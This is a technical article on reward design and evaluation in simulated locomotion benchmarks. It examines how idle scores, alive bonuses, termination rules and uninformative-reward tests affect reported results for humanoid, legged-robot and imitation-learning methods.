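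HumanoidBench's walking reward also multiplies terms for head height, an upright torso, small control inputs and forward speed. The head must now reach 1.65 metres for full credit, and the target speed is still 1 metre per second. The episode ends if the pelvis drops below 0.2 metres. By then the robot is almost on the floor and receives almost no reward, so ending the episode mainly removes its chance to get up again.

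The printed formula gives the target speed and a margin of 1 metre per second, but not the shape of the curve, which affects the idle score. If the speed factor falls linearly to zero, standing earns nothing. With the default bell curve, a motionless robot gets a speed factor of 0.1 and up to 100 points. If the code includes the suite's remainder, it gets up to 167.

Standing or holding a pose earns far more on several other tasks, which add their reward terms. The figures below ignore effort and assume the speed factor falls to zero.

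| Task | Idle behaviour | Points in 1,000 steps | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | stands still | 0 | 1,000 |
| Pole (walking between thin poles) | stands clear of the poles | 500 | 1,000 |
| Crawl | holds a crawling pose in the tunnel | 600 | 1,000 |
| Reach (touching a point with the left hand) | stands with its hand over a metre from the target | 5,000 | 20,000 |

The reaching task gives up to 5 points a step for keeping the pelvis upright, so its idle score is the same as that of Gym's Humanoid. If the target is within a metre of the hand, the robot gets another 5 points a step without reaching for it. An average over all the tasks would therefore mix tasks where standing gets almost nothing with tasks where it gets at least half the maximum score.

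### HumanoidBench scores next to the idle score

HumanoidBench tested four learning algorithms and drew a dashed line on each graph to mark rough success. Most scores fell below these lines, even on walking. A line is informative only if it is well above the idle score. On the walking task, a score above 167 requires some movement, whichever speed curve the code uses. On the pole task, the line would have to be above 550, because the default bell curve would add 50 points to the idle score in the table.

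The low walking scores came partly from the reward and partly from the number of joints the algorithms had to explore. Fixing the hands in place reduced the number of controls from 61 to 19, and the algorithms then learned to walk significantly faster, even though the task hadn't changed.

Later scores are much higher. Wizwand's *Humanoid Control on HumanoidBench* (2026), a page that collects published results, lists 927 points for walking and 749 for running with a method called MVR. If the speed factor includes the remainder, these scores require average speeds of at least 0.91 and 3.5 metres per second, against targets of 1 and 5. Both scores are far above what a stationary robot could earn. They are second-hand, so a researcher should check them against the original paper before comparing another method with them.

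The same page lists a method named FuRL at 1.6 points for walking and only 30 for standing. The standing task gives at least 0.8 points a step for standing still in the correct posture. A robot doing this would earn 30 points in less than a second, so FuRL's robot had probably not learned to balance. The walking score alone would not show this, because a robot that stood still throughout could get the same score if the speed factor were zero at a standstill.

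Multiplying rewards also didn't prevent robots from settling for survival on harder tasks, even when another movement would have earned more. HumanoidBench reports that, on the hurdle task, the robot ran at the expected speed but found poses in which it could hit the hurdle and stay stable, and did not go on to explore jumping. On the high-bar task, the robot held on to the bar to avoid ending the episode and struggled to swing its body round.

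### What a planner did with the rewards

*MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control* (Meser, Bhatt and colleagues, 2024) tested model predictive control, a method that needs no training, on HumanoidBench. At each step, a planner uses the simulator to search for the actions that would score best over the next short period. It carries out the first action, then plans again from the new position.

On HumanoidBench's task of pushing a box to a target, the robot threw itself into postures from which it couldn't recover, because the reward favours delivering the box quickly even if the robot falls over. The robot gets 1,000 points when the box reaches the target, and until then it loses points for the distances from box to target and from hand to box. The reward has no term for posture, and the episode ends as soon as the box arrives.

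On the walking task, the robot earned a fairly high reward at first, but when Meser and colleagues extended the episode, the median reward fell almost to zero. They then added seven terms that encouraged stability, including keeping the centre of mass over the feet, holding a standard posture and using less control. Three more terms measured distances between the hands, the object and its target. With the new terms, the planner kept the walking reward at its maximum of 1. The comparison still used HumanoidBench's original reward, so the extra terms did not directly add to the planner's score.

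The added terms also cut the standing robot's average squared joint speed from 1.49 to 0.01. The original standing reward penalises movement of the body as a whole but does not directly penalise joint speed, so a robot can shake its limbs and still score well.

The walking failure is weaker evidence against the reward than the pushing failure. The planner planned only 0.35 seconds ahead, and a humanoid can take longer than that to fall. A robot could lean forward, reach the target speed and earn full reward in that time, even if it was bound to fall soon afterwards. A planner with a longer horizon would account for the reward lost by falling and might avoid the fall without any extra terms.

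Meser and colleagues also blame short episodes, and say a walking episode lasts 2 seconds. But a HumanoidBench episode has 1,000 control steps at 50 steps a second, so it lasts 20 seconds. They may have counted physics steps instead of control steps, since 1,000 physics steps of 0.002 seconds each take 2 seconds. If so, the collapse after 2 seconds would have happened well within a normal HumanoidBench episode and would already have lowered the benchmark's own score.

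### Why a strong optimiser can test a reward

A learner may get a low score because the reward is at fault or because it failed to find a good policy. But a single case of an optimiser scoring highly by doing something the designer didn't want is enough to show a fault in the reward. A stronger optimiser is more likely to find such a case. A planner is especially convenient because the designer can change the reward and see the effect without training a new policy.

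When Tassa and colleagues built the Control Suite, they ran a variety of learning algorithms on every task to look for "cheats", meaning solutions very different from the intended one. They revised each task until they were satisfied that the physics could not be exploited and that at least one algorithm solved the task correctly. They put tasks that no algorithm solved into a separate set outside the main benchmark.

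Finding no exploit with this test doesn't prove that the reward is sound, because a better optimiser might still find one. The planner also looks only a short way ahead. It readily found the quick, reckless push that one reward favoured, but it would be less likely to find a behaviour that loses points for several seconds before gaining them. Running the planner with planning periods of different lengths would help to separate faults in the reward from the effects of this limit. These runs would be slow, since Meser and colleagues needed about 25 minutes on a laptop to plan 8 seconds of walking.

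### Two hoppers that rank algorithms differently

A bounded reward does not guarantee that an algorithm that did well on Gym will also do well on the Control Suite. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton tested this in *Can we hop in general?* with Hopper, which exists in both. Unlike Gym's version, the suite's version keeps the reward between 0 and 1 and runs for all 1,000 steps even if the hopper falls, giving no reward while it is down. It also has an extra joint in the torso.

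They ran SAC and two algorithms that learn a model of the environment, MBPO and ALM, with 30 random seeds. On Gym's Hopper, both model-based algorithms matched or beat SAC. On the suite's Hopper, they earned no reward, while SAC earned some but struggled. A researcher who tested only on Gym would have recommended the model-based algorithms without seeing this failure.

To test whether termination explained the difference, they also ran Gym's Hopper without ending the episode after a fall. SAC and ALM scored about as well as before, so termination explains little of the gap for them. It may explain part of the gap for MBPO, which did worse.

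The experiment can't show how much of the rest came from the reward, because the reward and the extra joint changed together. The starting position probably matters too. According to Tassa and colleagues, the suite's hopper starts in a random configuration, so it may have to get up before it can hop, whereas Gym's starts upright. Giving Gym's hopper the bounded reward while keeping its body and starting position would isolate the reward's effect. The algorithms' settings also came from work on Gym, although moderate tuning did not fix MBPO's or ALM's poor performance. TD-MPC2, a more recent model-based method, does perform well on the suite's Hopper.

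Termination had a clearer effect on a fourth algorithm, DIAYN, which learns without any task reward by trying to produce behaviours that a classifier can tell apart. "Diversity Is All You Need", which introduced the algorithm, reported a variety of movements on Gym's Hopper, where falling ends the episode. On the suite's hopper, almost every behaviour that Voelcker and colleagues displayed settled into a fixed pose within 50 to 100 steps and held it for the rest of the episode. A classifier can easily tell different poses apart, and without termination the hopper could hold one even while lying on the ground.

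## Legged robots rewarded for following a commanded speed, and what they earn by standing

A robot trained in simulation for real-world use has to follow an operator's commands, which may be to walk slowly, turn or stop. Designers usually train such robots by velocity tracking. The learner receives a commanded velocity, which changes during training, and earns more reward the closer the robot's velocity is to it. *Mind Your Steps* (2026), which trains humanoids to place their feet on chosen spots, describes this kind of reward as standard and uses it for comparison.

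The usual formula is

tracking reward = w × exp(−e² / σ)

where e is the difference between the commanded and actual velocity, w is the weight, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. A robot that follows its command exactly earns w. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config*, from a community successor to the legged_gym training code, lists 0.25 as the default σ. The code in LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* applies the formula to the squared errors in forward and sideways speed, added together.

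A motionless robot's speed error equals the commanded speed, so it receives a reward of w × exp(−command² / σ). The table shows this reward as a share of the full tracking reward.

| Commanded speed | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.25 m/s | 78% | 88% | 94% |
| 0.5 m/s | 37% | 61% | 78% |
| 1 m/s | 2% | 14% | 37% |

The last column applies to *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which leaves the squared error unscaled.

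Most of these rewards have a second term of the same form for the turning rate. When the command is to walk straight ahead, the commanded turning rate is zero, so a motionless robot earns that term in full. MotrixLab's *Unitree GO1 Locomotion* gives linear speed a weight of 1 and turning a weight of 0.5. With σ at 0.25 for both, a robot that stands still when told to walk at 0.5 metres per second earns 58% of the maximum combined tracking reward.

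Designers accept that robots can earn some of the exponential reward by standing still, because the reward never falls below zero, however badly the robot misses its target, and it can produce closer tracking. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), robots trained on a squared-error reward followed commands less accurately than robots trained on an exponential one. The gap closed when the experimenters switched to the exponential, but they also adjusted the weights at the same time, so the shape of the curve may not explain all of the improvement.

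### When penalties make standing the better choice

At low commanded speeds, a robot gains little tracking reward by walking instead of standing. With w at 1 and σ at 0.25, perfectly tracking a command of 0.25 metres per second earns only 0.22 points more per step than standing. If walking adds more than that in penalties for effort and jerky movement, the robot scores higher by standing.

MotrixLab's weights for the Go1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, show how quickly those penalties can add up. Suppose the code squares each quantity, as such rewards usually do. A gait that bobs up and down at 0.2 metres per second then loses 0.08 points a step, rocking at 1 radian per second costs another 0.05, and joint accelerations of 200 radians per second squared cost 0.12. The total is 0.25. (MotrixLab also rewards the robot for keeping its feet in the air between steps, which may win some of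 this back.)

The next table gives the commanded speed below which a robot earns more reward by standing still than by walking with a speed error of 0.1 metres per second.

| Extra penalty for walking, per step | Standing earns more below |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 m/s |
| 0.1 | 0.19 m/s |
| 0.25 | 0.29 m/s |
| 0.5 | 0.44 m/s |

Because the policy receives the commanded speed as an input, it can learn to stand still when that speed is low and walk when it is high. Its average return may then look good even though the robot doesn't move when an operator commands a slow walk.

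*S2M-Trek* (2026) trains a wheel-legged robot to carry loose balls on a plate, a task in which standing still is the obvious way to keep the balls from rolling. It keeps the penalties on the balls' movement small to avoid "forcing the controller to freeze the robot". At a commanded speed of 0.5 metres per second, freezing would lose 0.95 points of tracking reward per step, while the penalty for a ball rolling at that speed is about 0.01. At 0.1 metres per second, freezing would lose only 0.06 points, about the same as the penalty for a ball bouncing at 0.2 metres per second.

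Another approach is to stop commanding low speeds. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.isaacsim_envs.a1_walking* changes any speed command of 0.2 metres per second or less to zero, which makes standing the correct response. But the robot then gets no practice at walking that slowly, and if σ is 0.25, it can still earn about 85% of the full tracking reward by standing still when the command is just above the cutoff.

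When the commanded speed is high, a robot early in training can get stuck standing even though standing earns almost nothing. A motionless robot told to run at 2 metres per second gains less than a millionth of a point by speeding up to 0.1 metres per second, and any penalty outweighs that gain. A common solution is to start with slow commands and widen the range as the robot improves.

Penalties that suit one robot may also be too heavy for another. This may have happened to the GitHub user RainJCloude, who copied the ANYmal robot's reward functions to train a Solo12 and found that the robots would not walk on flat ground.

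### Clipping the reward at zero

Early in training, a flailing robot can lose more in penalties than it earns for tracking the commanded speed, so it scores higher by falling over at once and ending the episode. The same exploit affects some learned rewards that are negative on every step.

LeggedGym-Ex prevents this by replacing any negative total reward with zero by default. But the learner then gets no immediate sign of progress when it improves a behaviour whose total stays negative. If the robot's flailing improves from −0.5 to −0.2 points a step, for example, its reward remains zero. Standing under a command of 0.5 metres per second earns about 0.37 minus a small effort penalty, so it may be the first behaviour the learner finds that earns any reward.

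Clipping also limits the penalty for a violent movement. If a lunge incurs 5 points of penalties, the robot loses only the positive reward it would have earned on that step, so a policy can concentrate its roughest movements in a few steps and avoid most of the penalties for them.

LeggedGym-Ex logs each reward term before it clips the total, so the logged terms may add up to a negative number on steps where the learner received zero. Anyone checking the logged terms against the reward has to clip their sum first.

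### Adding a constant for survival

In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained three humanoids, including Boston Dynamics' Atlas R1, to walk like people while following velocity commands. Their reward includes a constant 30 points a step, which they say is meant to encourage longer episodes and keep the total reward positive.

The size of the constant makes sense in the first stage of training, when the robot imitates recordings of human movement. That stage's reward subtracts the square of each tracking error, so it can become very negative. On the Unitree G1, if all the errors in the formula were equal and no other terms applied, the total would turn negative at an error of about 2 without the constant and about 3.5 with it. (The errors are measured relative to how much each quantity varies in the recording.)

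In a later stage, the robot also practises following random velocity commands. This part of the reward has no squared tracking error, and following a command perfectly earns 10 points, 5 for linear speed and 5 for turning. The constant for survival is still 30, which is three quarters of the maximum reward before penalties.

The break-even formula used for Gym's Humanoid shows how this affects the choice between standing and walking. The table assumes that the command is to walk straight ahead, that the walker tracks it perfectly, and that there are no penalties. It uses the paper's σ of 0.25 and discount factor of 0.99, with 50 time steps a second.

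| Commanded speed | Standing, as a share of the maximum | Average time before a fall at which walking breaks even | The same without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 97% | 70 s | 16 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 92% | 23 s | 4.3 s |
| 1 m/s | 88% | 14 s | 2.1 s |

A robot learning to walk from scratch could hardly meet these conditions. HuMBLE's robots learned to follow commands, probably because they could already walk when this stage began. Each practice episode also starts from a recorded pose that suits the command, so a robot told to walk fast is already moving. If the robot rarely falls, the constant hardly affects the choice.

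Zhang and colleagues trained a G1 policy without human recordings. They adjusted the constant survival bonus to suit the rest of the reward, and widened the range of commands only as the robot's tracking improved. Other G1 training settings use a much smaller bonus. *Parameter Tuning Guide* lists 0.15 for staying alive, 1 for linear speed and 0.5 for turning, so survival makes up about 9% of the three combined.

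A designer can also penalize falling. With an unlimited horizon, a single penalty of T for a fall ranks policies in the same order as a survival bonus of (1 − γ)T on every step. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* lists settings copied from the Isaac Lab simulator. These subtract 200 points for termination, which at γ = 0.99 is equivalent to a bonus of 2 points a step, twice the largest reward for linear speed. The penalty can therefore make a learner as cautious as a large bonus would. The idle score doesn't reveal this, because a standing robot never incurs the penalty.

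A penalty can also be too small to stop a robot from falling on purpose. *Learning Velocity-based Humanoid Locomotion* (2024) subtracts 1 point for early termination. At the same discount factor, that would deter deliberate falls only if the robot's other rewards averaged no worse than −0.01 a step.

### A reward that is zero at rest

*A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) trains a simulated rat to run at a target speed with a reward that has no idle payment:

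reward = max(0, 1 − |speed − target| / target)

The rat earns nothing at rest and 1 point a step at the target speed, whatever the target, so walking can gain a full point a step over standing even when the target is low. The reward rises linearly with forward speed from rest to the target and is never negative.

These properties would be useful for robots, but the formula can't handle a command to stop, because it divides by the target speed, which would be zero. The experiment avoided this by training a separate policy for each of seven target speeds. The formula also penalises errors much more heavily at slow targets. An error of 0.1 metres per second removes a tenth of the reward at a target of 1 metre per second and all of it at a target of 0.1.

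Policies trained from scratch on this reward matched the target speeds but moved unnaturally. A policy built on an earlier imitation method could not match targets above 0.5 metres per second. The experiment did not include an exponential reward on the same rat, so it does not show how much it helped to give zero reward for standing still.

*Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (2024) treats commands below 0.05 metres per second as stops and uses a separate reward formula for them. For faster commands, it adds the product of the actual and commanded velocities to an exponential tracking reward with σ = 0.5. This product is zero when the robot stands still. At a command of 1 metre per second, standing earns 7% of the reward for exact tracking, compared with 14% without the product. At 0.25 metres per second, the figure falls only from 88% to 83%,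 because the product for a robot on target is the square of the commanded velocity.

As printed, that formula also gives a higher reward for exceeding the commanded speed. Under a command of 1 metre per second, a robot moving at 1.3 metres per second earns about 2.14 points, compared with 2 for moving at exactly 1. Other penalties may prevent speeding in practice.

### Measuring what the robot does

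In *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, Van Marum and colleagues tested humanoid controllers without using the reward. They took five measurements on a real Digit robot: resistance to pushes, turning error, drift while turning, distance walked and energy used per metre. Their equipment was cheap enough for other laboratories to copy. To push the robot, for example, they tied it to a hanging weight, which a timer released after a fraction of a second.

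One study compared the manufacturer's controller with two learned ones. One learned controller was trained with a clock-based reward, which specifies when each foot should be on the ground. The other was trained with a new reward that leaves the timing to the robot but gives it points for having only one foot on the ground when it walks. Without those points or a substitute, the robot followed its commands by hopping on both feet, because a velocity-tracking reward gives hopping the same score as walking at the same velocity.

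For the distance test, van Marum and colleagues commanded a speed of 1 metre per second for 10 seconds and measured how far the robot went. The manufacturer's controller averaged 0.74 metres per second, the clock-based one 1.04 and the single-contact one 1.13. The single-contact controller had been slightly too slow in simulation, so its simulated tracking reward would not have predicted the overshoot. Both learned controllers used at least 33 joules per metre more than the manufacturer's.

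In push tests with forces of 79 to 214 newtons lasting 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, the single-contact controller sometimes survived a strong sideways push but fell after a weaker one. Its training pushes had lasted only 0.02 seconds. After retraining with longer pushes and the same reward, it passed every push test. It also drifted least when turning, possibly because the retraining held each command for longer. A hardware failure prevented the team from measuring its walking speed and energy use.

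No single measurement can rule out idling. A motionless robot could do well in the push tests and would not drift in the turning test, but it would miss the commanded rotation completely and cover none of the 10 metres.

The warning sign would have been much less obvious in the single-contact reward, whose printed weights add up to 1.02 points a step for walking, excluding an occasional reward or penalty when a foot lands. A robot that stood still under a command of 1 metre per second would earn about 0.77 points a step, mainly for good posture, smooth movement and not drifting sideways.

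### Testing each command separately

Averaging the tracking error over all commands can hide the fact that a robot ignores the slow ones. Researchers should instead plot the error against the commanded speed and add a line where the two are equal, which is where a motionless robot would fall. In HuMBLE's hardware tests, the Atlas D1 had a steady error of 0.20 metres per second at a command of 0.4, and 0.28 at a command of 2. The first error is half of what standing still would produce, and the second is 14%. In simulation, the error at 0.4 was only 0.03, so the plot should include hardware results as well.

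The tracking reward can be rescaled in the same way, so that standing scores 0 and perfect tracking scores 1:

(reward − idle payment) / (full reward − idle payment)

With σ at 0.25, a robot that walks at 0.1 metres per second when told to walk at 0.25 earns 91% of the tracking reward. Its rescaled score is 61%.

The distance test should cover slow commands too. Van Marum and colleagues ran theirs at 1 metre per second, a speed at which standing earns almost no reward. A controller could pass at that speed but stand still when commanded to move at 0.25 metres per second. A robot commanded to move at 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 metres per second for 20 seconds each should cover 2, 5 and 10 metres. The researcher can measure the distance from the starting point to the end point with a tape measure and divide it by the distance commanded.

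Stop commands need a separate score, because a motionless robot follows them perfectly. In the training scheme of van Marum and colleagues, about one command in five is a stop. Their reward gives up to 2.02 points per time step under a stop command, almost twice the total for walking, because the term that rewards landing after a long step is then fixed at 1. A policy's average return therefore depends partly on how many stop commands it received.

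Robots can also fail by marching on the spot when they should stand. HuMBLE's comparison policy receives an extra signal that shows whether the command is zero, which helps it stand still. A test of stopping should record how far the robot drifts and how often it lifts its feet, but not count a step taken to recover from a push as a failure. Van Marum and colleagues chose not to reward having both feet on the ground because that would penalize the steps that keep the robot from falling.

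## Benchmarks on which a learner scores well with an uninformative reward

The uninformative-reward test measures how well a learner scores after training on a reward that contains no useful information about the task. The researcher replaces the reward with zeros, a constant, random numbers or the negative of the real reward, trains as usual, and scores the finished policy with the real reward. If the score is high, the learner must have picked up the task from something other than the reward it trained on.

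The test is most useful for methods that infer the reward, either from an expert's demonstrations or from people's choices between pairs of clips. Researchers often evaluate these methods on tasks such as Hopper, hiding the real reward from the learner. They take a good score as evidence that the method inferred what the robot should do, but the task itself may have revealed much of that.

### How a fall rule reveals the task

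Suppose a learner gets the same reward c on every step, whatever the robot does. An episode of T steps then has a discounted value of

c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ)

If every episode has the same length, a constant reward of c per step gives all policies the same discounted return, so the reward provides no basis for choosing between them. If a fall ends the episode, a positive c favors staying up and a negative c favors falling immediately. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a robot that falls after 20 steps gets a return of about 18c, compared with 100c for one that never falls.

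The documentation for imitation, a software library for imitation and reward learning, notes that such a learner needs only one bit of information, the sign of the reward. The correct sign is enough to solve two simple tasks, driving a car up a mountain and balancing a pole on a cart. On Hopper, it is enough to keep the robot standing, which earns about 1,000 points over a full episode because the alive bonus is 1 per step.

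### Positive and negative rewards in imitation learning

Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL) trains two networks against each other. One of them, the discriminator, looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability D that they came from the expert's demonstrations. The other is the policy, which earns more reward the more its behaviour resembles the expert's. Researchers have used several formulas to turn D into a reward. All of them rise with D, but they differ in sign:

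| D | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that the first formula works like an alive bonus, since even a poor imitator earns something on every step. The second can never supply such a bonus. A perfect imitator, which the discriminator can't tell from the expert, has a D of 0.5 and loses 0.69 points a step, or 69 in discounted value if it never falls. A robot that imitates badly, with a D of 0.1, and falls after 20 steps loses only 42. (Clipping negative totals to zero, as some robot-training code does, removes this reason to fall.)

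Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well a learner could do when its reward was always positive but carried no other information. They used the positive reward formula with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every state and action, so the learner received a reward of 0.69 on every step and never saw a demonstration. It still scored about 1,000 on Hopper, roughly a third of the expert's score.

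Standing still for a full episode also earns about a third of the expert's score. The constant reward gave the learner no incentive to move forward, so it had probably learned mainly to balance. "A third of expert performance" therefore probably overstates how much it hopped.

The untrained discriminator also beat behaviour cloning, but Kostrikov and colleagues had kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make imitation harder. They acknowledge that behaviour cloning is competitive with GAIL when trained on the full demonstrations.

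A positive reward can lead a learner to delay finishing a task when finishing ends the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with three states, where the expert moves from the first to the second and then to the goal. A learner can step back from the second state to the first and repeat the opening move before finishing. The opening move earns 0.69 points, the final move 1.10, and the step back nothing, because the expert never took it. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the detour earns 2.44 points, compared with 1.78 for copying the expert. A robot can exploit the same reward by making small movements near the expert's states without doing the task.

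### Learning a reward for the end of the episode

Both problems arise because the usual code gives zero reward after termination. Zero is worse than any positive reward and better than any negative one, so whether the learner is better off ending the episode depends on the sign of the reward.

Kostrikov and colleagues instead treat a terminated robot as entering an absorbing state, which it never leaves, and use the discriminator to compute the reward there. They add a number to each state's description that is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 in every other state. If the expert never fell, only the learner's episodes contain falls, so the discriminator gives the absorbing state a low D and the learner keeps getting a low reward after it falls.

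Giving the absorbing state its own reward makes the sign of the reward formula irrelevant. Adding a constant k to the reward for every state, including the absorbing one, adds k/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, whether or not the robot falls. The learner therefore avoids falling only if the absorbing state has a lower reward than staying up. In a test where a simulated arm had to reach or push blocks quickly, the positive formula failed completely without this correction, even with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method learned quickly.

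The imitation library's developers object that the correction leaves the information leak in place and lets every algorithm exploit it equally. The discriminator still receives a signal for whether the episode has ended, which on Hopper depends on a hand-written rule for detecting falls. An expert that hops for 1,000 steps never triggers the rule, so a learner can learn to stay up without learning anything about how the expert moves.

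The objection is right about benchmarks, but the correction is still reasonable. Kostrikov and colleagues wanted an algorithm that works without a different formula for each task, and a user with a real robot would want it to learn from falls. A researcher testing whether the algorithm inferred the reward needs a task where falls don't provide a clue.

### Rewards that can take either sign

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) recommends the third formula in the table. This formula gives zero reward when D is 0.5, so an untrained discriminator gives the learner no incentive to survive or to end the episode. Once the discriminator can recognize the expert, a learner that goes back to repeat a rewarded move also loses reward for the steps back.

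They tested the formulas on five tasks in which an agent moves around a small grid. In some, the episode ended only when the agent succeeded. In others, it could also end with a failure, such as opening the wrong door or stepping into lava. Three of the tasks show the pattern:

| Reward | Empty room | Four doors, one correct | Room with lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, trained discriminator | 3% | 0% | 0% |
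| Positive constant | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative, trained discriminator | 100% | 93% | 85% |
| Negative constant | 100% | 38% | 65% |
| Correction by Kostrikov and colleagues | 100% | 26% | 76% |
| Neutral | 100% | 97% | 97% |

In the empty room, a constant negative reward solved the task every time without any demonstrations, whereas in Hopper it is a constant positive reward that scores well. With four doors, the same negative reward only made the agent hurry to open one of them. It succeeded 38% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from picking a door at random.

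Jena and colleagues blame the correction's low score on the absorbing state, which looks the same whichever door the agent opened. However, they tested their own version of the method, with a different learning algorithm from the original, so their implementation may have contributed to the low score.

The neutral formula may do less well on locomotion, which they did not test. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes a clumsy robot from an expert, so D is low and the neutral reward is negative. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that learners using this formula often end the episode early to escape the penalty. That tendency partly helps in the grid tasks, where an agent has to end the episode to succeed, but not with a hopper, which has to keep the episode going.

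### Tools for finding and removing the leak

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks that show whether an algorithm is biased toward prolonging an episode or ending it. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps or leave through an exit that ends the episode. EarlyTerm+ gives 1 point per step, so the agent should stay, while EarlyTerm− subtracts 1 point per step, so it should leave. An algorithm that has inferred the reward should pass both.

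None of the three published implementations of GAIL did well on both EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the opposite. Two laboratories could therefore report quite different GAIL scores on Hopper only because they used different implementations.

Freire and colleagues also tested an algorithm that learns a reward from comparisons between clips. It matched the expert in some runs and did no better than random in others. The clips all had the same length and therefore the same total reward, so the comparisons contained no information. The algorithm kept its random initial reward, which sometimes had the right sign.

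A designer can remove the leak by making every episode last the same number of steps. The seals suite, a set of test tasks that includes the two above, provides versions of the MuJoCo tasks without informative episode endings or other clues, such as a score in the observation. A hopper that falls in such a task stays down until the time limit, and the learner learns nothing from a constant reward. Training takes longer because the learner spends many steps on robots that have already fallen.

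A fixed length doesn't change the idle score, which remains the right floor when the researcher scores a policy with the real reward.

The imitation library enforces fixed lengths. By default, it stops with an error if someone trains GAIL, a related method called AIRL or its comparison-based algorithm on a task whose episodes vary in length. Users can override the error with the setting allow_variable_horizon=True. The developers accept three reasons for doing so:

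- studying the bias itself
- checking that the software still runs on such tasks
- training a complex behaviour when the rule for ending an episode is trivial, such as a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube and whose episode ends if it falls

In the last case, they ask researchers to disclose the clue prominently. Ordinary walking benchmarks fit this exception poorly because staying upright is a large part of the score. The check doesn't apply to behaviour cloning or DAgger, a related method, because both learn from individual steps and can't use the length of an episode.

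### Recorded data with the rewards removed

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner trains only on recorded data and never acts in the environment. The uninformative-reward test is easy to run in this setting because the researcher only has to overwrite the rewards in the data file.

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced every reward in the D4RL recordings with either zero or the dataset's average reward, then trained policies with Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR). In the table, "medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy and "medium-replay" recordings come from the many policies that preceded it.

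| Recordings | True reward | Average | Zero | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | 20.0% |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 4,138.2 | 3,934.7 | 3,830.2 | 4.6% |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 669.9 | 401.7 | 560.5 | 11.4% |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | 0% |
| Hopper, random | 123.3 | 129.8 | 29.1 | 0% |
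| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,045.6 | 1,127.4 | 954.6 | 0% |
| Hopper, medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 0% |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 623.0 | 615.8 | 587.3 | 1.2% |
| Hopper, expert | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 | 0% |

The last column measures how much of the score depends on the reward:

degradation = max(true − best, 0) / (true − worst)

Here "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest of the scores from training with the average reward, training with zero reward, and following a random policy. The random policy scored −285.8 on HalfCheetah and 18.3 on Hopper. To test their own method, which learns rewards from comparisons, Shin and colleagues kept only datasets with a degradation of about 20% or more. The random HalfCheetah recordings were the only locomotion dataset that qualified.

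That dataset is a weak test of running. The policy trained with the true reward scored 11 points, barely better than a motionless cheetah, which scores 0. Shin and colleagues later rescaled scores so that a random policy got 0 and the policy trained with the true reward got 100, which puts a motionless cheetah at 96. Their method scored 96.1 with comparisons chosen at random and 113.7 with the most informative ones. A score of 113.7 corresponds to about 52 points on the original scale, or at least 2.6 metres in 50 seconds.

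Low degradation can also mean that the algorithm made poor use of the true reward. AWR scored 4,096 on medium HalfCheetah recordings but 468 on expert ones, although the expert recordings show better running. If an algorithm learns this badly even with the true reward, replacing the reward can't make much difference.

The columns for zero and average rewards show the effect of the clue from episode length. AWR copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those followed by higher returns than expected. With zero rewards, all the weights are equal, and AWR becomes ordinary behaviour cloning. With a positive constant reward, actions that lead to longer recordings get more weight. On Hopper, where falls cut recordings short, AWR scored higher with the average reward than with zero on all five datasets. On HalfCheetah, where every episode has the same length, it scored higher with the average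 reward on three datasets and lower on two. These results fit the mechanism but are only suggestive, since each score comes from three training runs.

### Policies that stay up with the reward reversed

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) went further by training five algorithms on the negative of the true reward, as well as on zeros and random numbers between 0 and 1. The next table gives the Hopper scores for one of them, Adversarially Trained Actor Critic (ATAC), on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The average number of steps before the episode ended is in brackets.

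| Recordings | Recorded behaviour | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.2 (22) | 5.6 (79) | 22.6 (714) | 18.4 (553) | 30.5 (959) |
| Medium | 44.3 (457) | 84.8 (808) | 94.0 (1,000) | 92.3 (999) | 91.5 (998) |
| Medium-replay | 15.0 (197) | 101.5 (1,000) | 65.7 (905) | 77.2 (909) | 48.1 (910) |

On Walker2d, ATAC trained on medium recordings stayed up for an average of at least 998 steps with each of the wrong rewards, compared with 977 with the true reward and 840 in the recordings. When trained on random recordings, it stayed up for 150 to 231 steps with the wrong rewards, although the recorded walkers fell after about 20.

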